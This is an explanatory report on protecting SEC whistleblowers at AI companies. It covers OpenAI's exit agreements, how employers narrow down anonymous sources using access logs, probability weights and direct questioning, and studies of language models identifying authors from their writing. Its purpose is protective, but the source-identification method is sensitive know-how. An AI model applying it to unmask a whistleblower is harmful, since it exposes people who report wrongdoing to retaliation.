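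OpenAI revised its *Raising Concerns Policy* in January 2026. Under the revised policy, staff are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority", including the SEC and Congress, and don't have to notify the company in advance (OpenAI, 2026). Someone who relies on the current policy therefore doesn't need the company's consent either. Confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, subject to their right to make protected disclosures (OpenAI, 2026). An employee who wants to send the SEC technical documents should therefore have a lawyer check that the disclosure is protected.

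AIWI's main criticism is that the policy's protection from retaliation may be voluntary and not legally binding. The concern is fair, since OpenAI can rewrite the policy. But Rule 21F-17(a) binds OpenAI regardless of its policy, and the policy would count against the company if it later tried to punish someone for contacting the SEC.

Staff at other AI companies may have less to rely on. AIWI cites the January 2026 edition of the FLI AI Safety Index, which rates AI companies on their safety practices. The index gave Anthropic full marks for stating explicitly that its agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety. It gave zero to five companies, including Meta and xAI, because they had disclosed no such protection. Those companies' contracts may still be lawful, but employees have to read their own to find out.

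### What the SEC has done

The SEC doesn't seem to have taken any public action against OpenAI over these contracts. The agency told Business Insider that it doesn't comment on the "existence or nonexistence of a possible whistleblower submission" (*Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC*, 2024). It may have investigated and found no violation, decided the matter was too small, or never opened a case. It may also still be investigating.

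A public settlement during most of this period would probably have been noticed. Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) describes Foot Locker's May 2026 settlement as the first of its kind since January 2025, and the first under the SEC's current chair, Paul Atkins. The settlement came almost two years after the last of the company's offending contracts, so a long silence doesn't prove that the SEC has dropped a case. But the 16-month gap between settlements suggests that the new leadership gave such cases less priority than its predecessors did.

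The penalty was also small. Foot Locker paid $148,000, and about 148 departing employees had signed its waiver between July 2020 and June 2024. That suggests a price of $1,000 per contract, well below many earlier penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). Monolith had paid roughly ten times as much, about $10,200 for each of its 22 agreements.

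The difference could decide whether the OpenAI whistleblowers receive an award, because the SEC pays awards only when sanctions exceed $1 million. Suppose that 500 former employees signed an unlawful exit agreement. At Foot Locker's rate per agreement, OpenAI would pay $500,000 and there would be no award. At Monolith's rate, it would pay about $5.1 million, and the award would be between $510,000 and $1.5 million. If the unlawful terms were also in employment contracts, there could be more than 1,000 agreements, and then even Foot Locker's rate would be enough for an award.

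Reporting a contract today will probably lead to a modest penalty for the company and quite possibly no award for the whistleblower. The SEC doesn't have to set penalties per contract, though, and J.P. Morgan's penalty was much higher, at $18 million. The main benefit of reporting may be that the company changes its contracts, which OpenAI had started to do under pressure from the press.

### What kept the whistleblowers hidden

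Kohn revealed very little about his clients. His letter referred to "one or more" of them, without giving a number. His statement described them as employees or former employees, so it was unclear whether they still worked at OpenAI. His firm kept the complaint and its exhibits private. Its public list of violations described the clauses in general terms, without quoting any wording that might have come from a particular version of the contract.

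The evidence made the whistleblowers even harder to identify. If they had reported only the exit agreement, the anonymity set would have included the 500 or so people who may have signed it, plus anyone in management, human resources or the legal department who had handled it. Current employees could also have got a copy from a former colleague. Kohn's letter also concerned employment contracts, which would expand the set to include the whole staff. OpenAI had roughly 770 employees at the start of 2024 and more than 1,500 late in the year, according to CIO&Leader's *OpenAI plans to scale upto 8,000 employees by 2026*. Adding the 500 former employees gives a group of about 1,300 to 2,000.

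These numbers are rough because the LessWrong estimate came from an incomplete list of former staff and the headcount came from a trade magazine. But even if the group was only 250 people, and OpenAI had no other clues, each person would have had a 0.4% chance of being the sole whistleblower, compared with 20% in a team of five.

An employer usually has other clues. OpenAI could have started with people who had publicly criticized its contracts, such as the five former employees who signed the Right to Warn letter by name. Nothing public shows that any of them filed the complaint. But if the company had thought there was a 50% chance that the source was one of those five, and had divided the other 50% evenly among the other 495 people who signed exit agreements, it would have given each of the five a 10% chance of being the source and everyone else about 0.1%. A large group therefore gives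 much less protection to members who have publicly criticized the company than to the rest.

A single detail could also have narrowed the group of possible whistleblowers. OpenAI's exit agreements changed over the years, and one person who worked there in 2017 recalled that their agreement didn't threaten to take away equity, because they had none. Quoting an old version would have pointed to people who left while OpenAI was using it. Describing someone's refusal to sign would have narrowed the group even more, since Kokotajlo was the only person widely known at the time to have refused.

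One of the whistleblowers took an extra risk by speaking to the Post, though anonymously. According to PYMNTS, this person said the contracts sent a message that "we don't want … employees talking to federal regulators". The quotation gives an opinion about the contracts and reveals no private facts, so it probably did little to help OpenAI identify the speaker. But the Post described the speaker as "one of the whistleblowers", which implied that there were several, something Kohn had carefully avoided confirming.

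Kohn's request that the SEC inspect every contract with a nondisclosure clause was safe for his clients too, because it did not point to any particular person. The complaint also asked for an investigation of the misconduct that employees might have been afraid to report. That request was riskier because far fewer people would have known about the misconduct.

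## How an employer can identify the source in a small team

So many people had signed OpenAI's contracts that a report about them revealed little about who had made it. But if only eight people know about a failed safety test and the SEC starts asking about it, the company has a list of eight possible sources.

The employer normally sees the SEC's investigation but not the tip. The investigation may start with a notice to preserve certain documents or a request for records. Later, the employer sees what questions SEC staff ask employees and what exhibits they show them. It can compare all of this with what it already knows about its employees.

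### What the SEC's questions give away

A broad request from the SEC reveals little about the source. If the SEC asks an AI company for everything it has told investors about safety, the idea could have come from a rival, a journalist or an investigator who read the news. A request for the results of a cyber evaluation that finished on May 3 suggests that someone who knew about the evaluation has spoken to the SEC. If investigators ask for an unpublished memo by its title, the source has probably read it or seen a reference to it. If they ask an executive what she said when a particular slide came up, the source was probably in the meeting or heard about it from someone who was.

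The employer can then check calendars, project lists and mailing lists to see who knew about the subject, old emails and complaints to human resources to see who objected, and access logs to see who opened the files. Filing through a lawyer doesn't prevent this, because the SEC has to ask the company about the same test and the same memo whether or not it knows who the client is.

Past objections are an especially useful clue to the source's identity. According to the *2020 OWB Annual Report* (2020), from the SEC's Office of the Whistleblower, about 68% of the people who had won an award since the program began were current or former insiders of the organization they reported. Of those insiders, about 84% had first raised their concerns internally or understood that a supervisor or compliance staff already knew. For the following year alone, the figures were about 60% and more than 75%, according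 to the SEC's *OWB 2021 Annual Report* (2021).

These figures describe people who won awards, who may differ from others who file. They also include people who never objected but believed their boss already knew. And they don't show what share of objectors go to the SEC, which is probably small. But it is still sensible for an employer to look first at the people who complained.

AI companies may be able to search their records unusually fast. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* describes a tool that OpenAI's security team is said to use against leaks to the press. The team gives it a news story, and the tool searches internal documents, Slack messages and email for the same information and lists who had access to it. The account comes from one unnamed person who spoke to The Information, a technology news site, and it is unclear whether the tool has ever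 caught anyone. The report doesn't connect the tool with tips to the SEC, but a company that had one could presumably give it the text of a subpoena as easily as a news story.

A list of people with access may not narrow the search, since everyone in a small team may have access to everything. A record of who opened a file is more informative, but it can mislead because someone can read a memo on a colleague's screen or hear about it over lunch without appearing in the log.

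### An invented example

Suppose eight people at an AI company knew that a model had failed a safety test, and three of them objected when the company told investors it had passed. The SEC asks for the test records. The employer assumes one of the eight is the source and thinks each objector is four times as likely to report as each of the other five.

The employer can turn this into probabilities by giving each of the three objectors a weight of 4 and each of the other five people a weight of 1. The weights add up to 17, so each objector has a 4/17 chance of being the source and each of the others has a 1/17 chance.

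The SEC then asks for a particular memo. The access log shows that only three of the eight people opened it: two of the objectors and one person who hadn't objected. If the employer assumes the source opened the memo, it can rule out the other five people. The remaining weights are 4, 4 and 1, for a total of 9.

| What the employer knows | Each objector still suspected | Each other person still suspected |
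|---|---|---|
| Eight people knew of the test, and three had objected | 4/17 (24%) | 1/17 (6%) |
| Two objectors and one other person opened the memo | 4/9 (44%) | 1/9 (11%) |
| One of those two objectors denies being the source, and the employer believes it | 4/5 (80%) | 1/5 (20%) |

Suppose instead that the tip concerns a contract that 1,000 people signed, 50 of whom had criticized it. With the same factor of four, the weights add up to 1,150. Each critic has a 4/1,150 chance of being the source, or about 0.3%, and each of the other signers has less than a 0.1% chance.

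The factor of four is invented, but it is not extreme. It implies a 71% chance that the source is one of the three objectors, slightly below the 75% to 84% in the SEC's figures for insiders who won awards. A higher factor would change the result only slightly. If the employer thought objectors were nine times as likely to report, each of the two objectors who opened the memo would have a 47% chance of being the source, instead of 44%. Neither one's chance could exceed 50% unless the employer had a reason to suspect one more than the other.

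An objector is therefore best protected when someone else who opened the memo also objected. If only one objector and two people who hadn't objected had opened it, the objector's chance of being the source would have been 4/6, or 67%.

Several other assumptions matter:

- The investigation began with a tip from this group. The SEC opens some cases for other reasons, and about 44% of the people who won awards in fiscal 2021 did so for helping with an investigation that already existed. If the employer thought there was only an even chance that any of the eight had reported, every figure in the table would halve.
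- The SEC learned about the memo from the source. It may instead have found a reference to it in documents that the company had already handed over.
- The log is complete, and the employer knows everyone who heard about the test. A forgotten contractor would lower everyone else's figure.
- There is only one source. In 12 of the 87 SEC cases that had led to awards by September 2020, two or more people had filed jointly. If the employer somehow knew that two of the last three suspects had filed together, each objector's chance would rise to 83%, because the two objectors would be four times as likely a pair as either of the mixed ones.

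Employers don't usually do this arithmetic, and a manager may treat the leading suspect as the culprit. Even after the request for the memo, a manager who picked one objector would be wrong more often than right. A company that pushed out both objectors would have an 89% chance of removing the source, but it would certainly punish at least one person who had told the SEC nothing. Someone who objects but doesn't report is therefore also at risk if a colleague reports.

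### A guess from an earlier complaint

The clearest real case is *Halliburton Company v. Administrative Review Board*, which the Fifth Circuit decided in 2014. Anthony Menendez worked on accounting policy at Halliburton, the energy services company, and thought the company was recording revenue improperly. In July 2005 he sent colleagues a memo about it. The chief accounting officer told him the memo was good but that he wasn't a "team player".

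Menendez filed a confidential complaint with the SEC on November 5, 2005, and kept raising the matter at work. On February 4, 2006, he emailed the same complaint to Halliburton's board. The company allowed staff to make such complaints anonymously, but he used his work account and gave his name. The email was forwarded to the general counsel, Bert Cornelison. Four days after Menendez sent it, the SEC told Cornelison that it was investigating and that the company had to keep certain documents.

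The SEC didn't say who had complained, but Cornelison had seen the email to the board and guessed it was Menendez. He told managers to preserve documents because "the SEC has opened an inquiry into the allegations of Mr. Menendez". The chief accounting officer forwarded his message the same day to 15 members of Menendez's group, including Menendez. Colleagues began to avoid Menendez, who went on leave and resigned that October.

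Filing through a lawyer would not have helped Menendez, since the SEC had not disclosed his name. He was identified because his signed complaint about the same subject reached the general counsel at almost the same time as the SEC's notice. The guess happened to be right, but the same reasoning would have led to Menendez even if a colleague had filed the tip. Cornelison's email presented the guess as a fact, so its readers had no reason to doubt it.

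It also happened at the very start of the investigation, which the SEC's staff ended in September 2006 without recommending any action. A whistleblower can therefore be exposed even if the tip never leads to a public case.

### A notebook with familiar handwriting

In the Pipeline Trading case, a document pointed to the source. Peter Earle had been a trader at Milstream, an affiliate of Pipeline Trading Systems, which ran a stock trading platform. According to Orrick, he gave the SEC his handwritten notebooks in early 2010. Pipeline settled with the SEC in October 2011.

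On April 25, 2012, the Wall Street Journal reported on its front page that the SEC had inadvertently revealed Earle as its source. According to Compliance Week's summary of the story, an SEC lawyer questioning an executive showed him a notebook full of jottings about trades, calls and meetings. The executive, who had once supervised Earle, recognized his handwriting and later told colleagues, "Pete's the whistleblower."

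The SEC denied that it had exposed anyone. Brown's *The SEC and Whitleblowers* reproduces a letter to the Journal from George Canellos, who ran the agency's New York office. Canellos wrote that the decision to use the notebooks was deliberate and that the lawyer had discussed it beforehand with a supervisor who attended the interview. He said it was already widely known among executives that Earle had approached the SEC after Milstream dismissed him. Several witnesses had volunteered this, and Earle had acknowledged it long before the SEC used the notebooks. The SEC had also collected notes from all of Milstream's roughly six traders, and showed the executive some of the others' notes as well as Earle's.

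The two accounts conflict mainly on whether the executives already knew. The SEC addressed this in detail in its letter, but it was defending itself, and outsiders can't check what the witnesses said. It didn't deny that the executive recognized the handwriting. The accounts are also partly compatible, since executives who had heard a rumor about Earle could have taken the notebook as confirmation.

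Mixing Earle's notes with his colleagues' was a sensible precaution, because an executive who knew nothing else would have had about six possible sources to consider. But it protects the source only if the SEC could have obtained the notes in some other way. If a company hands over everyone's notebooks under subpoena, an investigator can show any of them without revealing who came forward. But if the SEC has a notebook that only its owner had and the company never produced, that suggests the owner provided it. Orrick notes that it was unclear whether Pipeline had also produced Earle's notes.

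Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to the SEC about the case. According to *Sen. Grassley Seeks SEC Assurance on the Protection of Sensitive Whistleblower Information* (2012), on Jim Hamilton's blog, he asked whether the SEC regarded handwriting as information that could reveal a whistleblower's identity, whether it trained staff on this, and whether it could discipline someone who showed identifiable handwriting to the target of an investigation. Earle had probably already lost his job when the SEC exposed him, although Grassley's letter put the dismissal afterwards. Canellos said the dismissal came before Earle approached the SEC, and Compliance Week also describes him as a former employee at the time. The exposure may still have harmed him, since Grassley said that Earle had struggled to find work in the industry.

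A lawyer could have withheld Earle's name but could not have disguised his handwriting. A typed document can also reveal the source if it contains a nickname, a habitual phrase or a comment that only one reviewer made.

### When the employer asks people directly

HomeStreet, a Seattle bank, tried to identify a whistleblower and paid a penalty. The SEC's *In the Matter of HomeStreet, Inc. and Darrell van Amen* (2017) describes facts that resemble the imagined case of the failed safety test. HomeStreet had made about 20 fixed-rate loans and bought contracts called swaps to offset changes in their value. To keep a favorable accounting treatment, it had to test every quarter whether the swaps were effectively offsetting those changes. When a test failed, the bank's treasurer, Darrell van Amen, had staff change an input until it passed, or oversaw them doing so. The treasury group did this 64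 times between 2011 and 2014.

In October 2014, van Amen asked a junior employee to do it again. The employee and two colleagues refused and reported the request to human resources. They also told an executive, whom the SEC calls Executive A, and the four took the matter to senior management. The board investigated and concluded that the changes had been wrong but that van Amen had not meant to deceive anyone. On November 13, HomeStreet announced the errors in its quarterly report.

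The SEC sent HomeStreet a voluntary request for documents in April 2015. The bank suspected that a whistleblower complaint had prompted the request and began trying to find out who had made it. It later said it had done this to understand the investigation. But the bank had published the errors itself five months earlier, so the SEC could have learned of them that way. The SEC didn't state in its order whether there was a whistleblower.

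Of the three treasury employees who had objected, only one still worked at the bank, so it started with him. A senior executive asked him whether he had gone to the SEC and, when he said no, whether he knew who had. When the employee resigned, a second senior executive said at the exit interview that he thought he knew who was responsible. The second executive then called in Executive A and asked him the same two questions, and Executive A also said no to both.

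After Executive A left in June, the SEC asked him for information. He hired a lawyer, whose fees HomeStreet had promised to pay in an indemnification agreement. When the lawyer asked for payment in October, HomeStreet's lawyer suggested that the agreement might not cover a whistleblower. He wrote that they wouldn't need to debate this if Executive A stood by his denial and his lawyer knew of nothing to contradict it. Executive A's lawyer refused to confirm this and warned that withholding the money would almost certainly break Rule 21F-17(a). HomeStreet's lawyer asked twice more, in slightly different words, but didn't get the confirmation. The bank paid in full the next day. It had also paid legal costs for several other witnesses without asking any of them whether they had contacted the SEC.

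Direct questions can expose the source in a small group even if nobody confesses. Each believable denial shifts suspicion onto whoever is left, which is how suspicion of the second objector in the invented example rose from 44% to 80%. An employee who refuses to answer, perhaps on principle, may look like the source. HomeStreet could also press employees for an answer by using what it controlled, such as their jobs or the payment of their legal bills.

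The SEC found that the search violated Rule 21F-17(a), although it knew of nobody whom the bank had kept from talking. HomeStreet paid $500,000 and van Amen paid $20,000, neither admitting nor denying the findings. The bank's penalty also covered the accounting violations and a severance agreement that made departing staff give up whistleblower awards, so it is unclear how much of it was for the search. In *Financial Company Charged With Improper Accounting and Impeding Whistleblowers* (2017), the press release about the case, an SEC official said that companies were "severely missing the point" if they were more interested in finding a whistleblower than in finding out whether anyone broke the law.

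### How often employers find the source

There seems to be no published count of how often employers identify anonymous SEC whistleblowers. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) doesn't say how many people filed anonymously or how many of them their employers identified. It says that some of the joint whistleblowers who shared an award of about $12 million suffered hardships because they had reported, but it doesn't describe the hardships or explain how they came about.

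Platt's *Going Dark(er)* (2023) shows that the SEC's report for fiscal 2022 left out six kinds of information found in earlier reports, including the shares of award recipients who were insiders and who had first complained internally. Platt argues that nobody could use such totals to identify an individual, and he seems to be right. A company that already suspects one of eight people learns nothing about that person from a national percentage. But the omission means that prospective whistleblowers have to judge how much past objections matter from data that end in 2021.

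Even a more open SEC could not easily count how many whistleblowers are identified, because employers don't tell it whom they suspect. The three known cases became public through a lawsuit, a newspaper and an enforcement order. Such sources would miss an employer that guessed correctly and said nothing, as well as a whistleblower whom nobody suspected. The cases can therefore show how identification happens, but not how often.

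Many whistleblowers probably do stay hidden. The SEC edits its award orders before publishing them, and may remove the case name and the award percentage. Platt cites Bloomberg reporting from July 2022 that the agency had not named a company in a final award order since 2017. The SEC also posts a notice inviting award claims after nearly every case with sanctions above $1 million, whether or not anyone sent a tip, so a company can't tell from the notice whether it had a whistleblower.

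This hides award recipients from the public better than from their employers, who know what the SEC asked and whom it interviewed. But it may also keep an employer from ever confirming its guess. In the invented example, the company could be left indefinitely with two suspects, each 44% likely to be the source, and no proof against either, so a cautious company might do nothing.

Whistleblowers can also make themselves easier to identify after filing, sometimes by helping the investigation. According to the SEC's 2020 report, nearly all award recipients gave further help after their first tip, for example by answering questions or testifying. Each answer can lead the SEC to ask the company a more precise question, so the group of people who could be the source may shrink as the investigation goes on.

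An employer that searches for a source also takes a legal risk. The SEC penalized HomeStreet for asking questions to find its source. Halliburton correctly guessed that Menendez was the whistleblower and told his colleagues. The Fifth Circuit upheld both a ruling that this was illegal retaliation and a $30,000 award to him, even though an administrative judge had accepted that Halliburton meant him no harm. A company with competent lawyers will know that a single email naming a suspect can become the main evidence against it.

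How much this deters a large company is unclear. From the start of the program to its 2024 report, the SEC (2024) had brought 32 cases for impeding reports and five for retaliation, fewer than three a year in total. Several of the best-known cases were about the wording of contracts and involved no search for a whistleblower. A penalty like HomeStreet's would be trivial for an AI company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, although the publicity and distraction might not be.

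The law is also better at stopping employers from asking who the source is than from guessing. A company that receives a subpoena can legitimately find out who worked on the test, who received the memo and who objected, because it has to preserve their documents and prepare its defense. This gives it most of the evidence it needs to guess the source, without asking anyone whether they went to the SEC. A manager who quietly acts on the guess, by excluding someone from meetings or the next project, leaves much less evidence than HomeStreet's lawyer did.

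## How a lawyer can make a source in a small team harder to identify

A lawyer decides what goes into the tip, which influences the questions the SEC asks the company. The company will try to work out the source from those questions. The lawyer can't change who knew about a failed safety test or who objected to it. Lawyers recommend some of the measures described here in their published advice. Nobody seems to have tested whether any of them stops employers from finding the source, so the case for them rests mainly on what an employer can see.

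### Choosing evidence that many people hold

In the invented example, suppose the client is one of the two objectors who opened the memo about the failed test. Once the SEC asks for that memo, the company has three suspects, and each objector has a 44% chance of being the source. If the failed result also appears in a database that 60 people use, the lawyer can base the tip on the database and the company's statement to investors instead of the memo. The SEC then has no reason to ask for the memo by name, and the access log becomes much less useful for identifying the source.

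This may weaken the tip. The database might show only that the model failed, while the memo shows that executives knew. The SEC might still have a case, because some fraud charges require only negligence. But a smaller penalty could fall below the threshold for an award.

Details that only one person knew are the most likely to identify the client. If an executive told the client in private that investors "don't need to hear about this", an investigator who repeats the remark in an interview has effectively identified the client. Stock and Zuckerman, in *Anonymous Whistleblowing*, advise whistleblowers and their lawyers to weigh the value of such evidence against the risk of exposure before submitting it. Their advice draws on their experience with SEC clients, but they don't report how often clients who followed it stayed anonymous.

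A vague tip may go nowhere, though. According to the SEC's *Enforcement Manual* (2026), staff assess a tip for its apparent reliability, its detail and whether it describes a potential violation. A lawyer should therefore keep the details that let an investigator check the story, such as the date of the test and the exact words of the statement to investors. The lawyer should cut details that only show how close the client was to events, such as the private remark, which an investigator can't look up.

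As Stock and Zuckerman point out, a tip from a senior insider is more credible because such people often know who authorized a fraud. But a job title can identify its holder, so a reasonable compromise is for the lawyer to describe the client as "an employee with direct knowledge of the test results."

The lawyer can leave out only some details, because the SEC asks on Form TCR for "all facts pertinent to the alleged violation", and the client swears that the information is true, correct and complete to the best of their knowledge. The lawyer can choose among several pieces of evidence for the same fact, but can't write that the client never complained internally if they did. It is safer to state that the tip omits some details to protect the client, and that the lawyer will discuss them with investigators. An investigator who finds an unexplained gap may suspect dishonesty, which is the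 only ground on which the SEC can demand the client's signed form.

Holding details back can also cause delays and reduce an award. The SEC often asks to interview the whistleblower or the lawyer by phone, and a whistleblower can stay anonymous during the call or refuse it. The SEC may increase an award for helpful assistance, so a client who answers few questions may receive less. A lawyer who relays every question can check each answer before it goes out. SEC Whistleblower Advocate's *DiCello Levitt Expands Whistleblower Practice With Preeminent SEC Whistleblower Team* describes this as especially important when an investigation lasts for years. That is a law firm's account of its own service, but the reasoning is sound, because a client who is careful in the original tip can easily reveal an identifying detail by accident in a later answer.

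### Asking the SEC to request more than it needs

The lawyer can also ask SEC staff to request a wider class of records than the one the client knows about. In the example, the SEC could request records of all the safety tests the company ran that year. Suppose 60 people knew about those tests, and 10 of them had objected to at least one. If the company still thinks an objector is four times as likely to report as anyone else, the weights add up to 90 (10 × 4 for the objectors, plus 50 for the others). Each objector's chance of being the source is then 4/90, or about 4%, instead of 44%.

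That figure assumes the company can't tell which test the SEC cares about. If only one test that year contradicted what the company told investors, its lawyers will probably notice. Suppose they think there is an even chance that the request is really about the failed test and came from one of the eight people who knew about it. Each of the three people who objected to that test then has a 14% chance of being the source. This is still far lower than 44%, but a wide request gives less protection to someone whose subject stands out.

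The order of the requests also matters. If the company hands over the year's tests, including the memo, the SEC can later ask about the memo without revealing anything about the source, because the SEC could have found the memo in those files. If the SEC asks for the memo before the company has produced it, the company can again narrow the suspects to three people.

The lawyer can warn the SEC about the memo in Question 11 of Form TCR. A useful answer might read: "Only three people opened this memo. Please don't show it to anyone at the company or ask for it by title until the company has produced it." The lawyer can then use Question 12, which is for additional information, to suggest the wider class of records and explain why it is relevant.

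Such a warning reveals more about the client to the SEC. An investigator who learns that only three people opened the memo knows that the client is probably one of them. The law firm MoloLamken also cautions in *Can SEC whistleblowers remain anonymous?* that the government may be able to identify a whistleblower from the information they provide. The warning is still worthwhile for most clients, because they fear the employer more than the SEC. It is less worthwhile for somebody who worries about careless handling at the agency, such as the personal emails described in SEC OIG's *Investigative Summary*.

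The SEC decides which records to ask for, and the lawyer can only make suggestions. Under the manual, staff list the records they want, generally by category or type, and can require any they consider relevant or material to the inquiry. The manual is guidance and gives nobody enforceable rights, so a client has no remedy if an investigator ignores the lawyer's suggestion and asks for the memo by name.

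Investigators may have good reasons to refuse to make a wide request. It takes longer to answer and review, and the company may object that it is too broad. In its advice on drug companies, the SEC warns its staff that the records on one product can run to millions of pages. The lawyer is more likely to succeed if a wider request also helps the investigation. If the company told investors that every model it released that year had passed its safety tests, the SEC needs all the results to check the claim. If the statement was about one model, a request for the other models' results is harder to justify.

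There is some evidence that the SEC tries to protect its sources, but none that broad requests keep those sources from being identified. In the Pipeline case, the SEC mixed the whistleblower's notes with his colleagues', but the executive still recognized the handwriting.

### Hiding how many clients there are and whether they still work there

Kohn avoided saying how many OpenAI whistleblowers he represented or whether they still worked there. A lawyer for someone in a small team has even more reason to be vague. If one of the two objectors who opened the memo has left the company, and the lawyer reveals that the client still works there, the company can rule out the one who left, and the other's chance of being the source rises from 44% to 80%. Revealing that there are two clients would be slightly worse, raising each objector's chance to 83%.

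This measure has little downside, because the lawyer can be vague with the company, Congress and the press but precise with the SEC. Even on Form TCR, one "yes" covers anyone who is or was an officer, director, lawyer, employee, consultant or contractor of the company, so the answer doesn't reveal which role the client held. If investigators want to know whether the client can still see the company's records, the lawyer can tell them by phone. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *What Does Anonymous SEC Whistleblowing Involve?* advises the lawyer to keep personally identifiable information out of the forms. In a team of eight, a start date or the name of a former manager can be as revealing as an address.

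### Timing

A lawyer can avoid filing in the same week as the client's argument with a manager, resignation or bad performance review, so that the employer is less likely to connect the two. But the lawyer doesn't control when the SEC acts, which is the date the employer sees. The SEC may take weeks or months after the filing to send its first letter.

The Halliburton case shows that a client's behavior after filing can matter more than the filing date. Menendez filed three months before the SEC contacted the company, but an email he sent to the board four days before the SEC's notice gave him away. A client who has filed should avoid raising the same matter again at work, unless the danger is urgent or their job requires it. A client who has objected every week for a year shouldn't suddenly stop either, because colleagues may notice that too.

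A lawyer can help by filing after a public event that gives other people a reason to complain, such as a news story about the company's safety tests or a new annual report. SEC staff can open a preliminary inquiry based on a newspaper article or another agency's referral, and the manual sets a low threshold for this. If a story made the company think there was only an even chance that someone on its staff had gone to the SEC, each objector's 44% would fall to 22%.

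While the source waits for such an event, investors may lose money, the company may delete records, and a colleague may give the SEC the same information first. The SEC can also reduce an award for unreasonable delay. Waiting a few weeks may be worthwhile to separate the tip from a resignation, but it makes little sense to wait indefinitely for a story that may never appear.

### Using only documents from ordinary work

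Opening a file that the client doesn't normally use, or copying 50 files in one evening, leaves a new clue in the company's logs. A client who relies only on documents they already hold lawfully from their ordinary work adds no new entries. The client should also avoid reopening the memo just before filing. If all three suspects read it in May but only one opened it again in October, that person will look more suspicious than the other two.

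This may leave the SEC with less evidence at the start. The client may have to describe the memo from memory and could get a date wrong, so the lawyer should mark any uncertain details. The SEC can then get the memo from the company. The manual requires a company under subpoena to produce every version of a document that differs in any way, including a copy with handwritten notes. A client whose own notes are in the margin can therefore leave that copy where it is, so that the one the SEC later shows to an executive will have come from the company's files.

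This precaution also protects the client against accusations of taking more than they were entitled to. But it doesn't hide their identity if they were the only person whose job gave them the document.

### Whether writing style can identify the client

A lawyer who writes the tip from an interview with the client removes most of the client's writing style, which matters because language models can now recognize authors from their writing. This helps only if the employer reads the tip. It normally doesn't, but it might if the SEC has to produce the tip in a public case, or if someone sends a copy to Congress and it leaks. The leak-hunting tool that The Decoder described would work equally well on a lawyer's prose, because it matches facts rather than style.

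*Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) reports the test that most closely resembles an employer checking a document against a list of suspects. The researchers gave a system built on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, up to 500 earlier articles by each suspected journalist. The system compared features such as sentence length and vocabulary to judge whether any of the suspects had written a new article. Half of the test articles were by other people. The system's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the suspects' articles it found with how often its accusations were right, fell from 0.83 with one suspect to 0.60 with three and 0.36 with ten.

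With only ten sample articles per person, the score for three suspects fell to 0.31, but an AI company may have thousands of messages from every member of a team. Chat messages don't read like a legal complaint, which should make the comparison harder. On the other hand, GPT-4.1 is well behind current models.

Newer models can sometimes name the author of a text without a list of suspects. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text and no web access. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public. The result is worrying for AI company staff, many of whom write machine learning papers and reviews.

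Accuracy depended on how much information the model already had about the person. Fable 5.2 identified 76% of reviews by people it rated as very familiar, and none by people it rated as unknown. A well-known researcher is therefore at much greater risk from this method than an engineer who has never published. But an employer with eight suspects and samples of each one's writing could still identify the engineer, because comparing those samples doesn't require the engineer to be well known.

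A client's expertise can still identify them after a lawyer has removed their writing style. In one example from Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 identified a journal reviewer partly because he called himself "primarily a wellbeing researcher" and took a specialist position on a question in that field. Facts about someone's work can be enough even without a distinctive style. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used an AI agent to search the web for the people behind partly redacted interviews in which scientists discussed their work. The agent correctly identified 9 of 33, as far as the researchers could verify. Leaving in a client's research specialty and previous employer is therefore a larger risk than leaving in their style.

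Tests of rewriting give mixed results:

- Zhang and Zhang found that an ordinary AI paraphrase lowered the score for one suspect only from 0.83 to 0.76. Rewriting aimed at the features that had given the author away lowered it to 0.56, close to guessing.
- Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *I Am No One*, reduced authorship scores on blogs and reviews by 60% to 70% with rewriting that targeted each author's style.
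- Desai and colleagues found that AI rewriting cut the accuracy of two models on a set of private peer reviews from about 41% to 15%. On research papers, one model's accuracy barely changed, from 35% to 31%, probably because the subject matter remained.

These studies all tested rewriting by AI, not by lawyers. A lawyer who writes from notes probably removes at least as much of the client's style as a paraphrasing program does, because the lawyer uses none of the client's sentences. Quotations and attached memos in the client's words would still show that style. It is risky for clients at AI companies to disguise a draft with their employer's chatbot, because the employer may keep a copy.

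### When the group is too small

None of these measures can hide a client who is the only possible source. If an executive admitted the fraud to two people in an unrecorded conversation, no document request will lead the SEC to that admission. The SEC's questions about the conversation will point to those two people, and if only one of them had objected, there would be an 80% chance that person was the source. A wider request helps only if it produces a record from which the SEC could have learned the same fact.

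Someone who has already made the same complaint at work is in a similar position, even in a large group. Suppose 60 people knew about the tests and only the client had objected. With the usual factor of four, the client's chance of being the source would be about 6%. But if the client had emailed the chief legal officer the same allegation the SEC is now investigating, the company might think the client 100 times as likely to have reported it as anyone else. The client's chance would then be 63%. The lawyer can't fix this by leaving the email out of the tip, because the company already has it.

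A client in either position should decide on the assumption that the employer will guess. They could file under their own name, which the SEC still has to keep secret. Stock and Zuckerman note that revealing a whistleblower's identity to the agency can make it more likely to pursue the tip. Investigators can also judge the evidence more easily if they know how the person got it. The dated filing gives the client a clear record that they reported, which can help if they later have to prove retaliation. For someone the employer will suspect anyway, filing under their own name is often better than anonymity, which would make the tip less persuasive without hiding much.

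Waiting to file the tip makes sense if more people are likely to learn the information. A test result that two people know about in March may be in a report to the whole safety team by June, and the client could then base the tip on the report. If the client finds another job before filing, the employer has fewer ways to retaliate, though it could still give a bad reference.

Reporting together with colleagues gives the SEC several witnesses and makes it harder for the company to present the complaint as one person's grudge. It doesn't hide anyone, though, because if all three members of a team report, the company will be right whichever of them it suspects. Joining with colleagues works best if one of them can supply evidence that is available to many more people, because the tip might then not need the client's private knowledge. The colleagues would have to trust each other, and a shared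 lawyer would have to check for conflicts of interest.

Not filing is also a reasonable choice if the evidence is thin, the harm to investors is small and the client can't afford to lose the job. It doesn't guarantee safety, because a colleague may report the same facts and the company may suspect the person who objected. Before deciding, the client should discuss with the lawyer who else could have known, what records the SEC could find without the client's help, and what the client would do if their manager guessed that they were the source.

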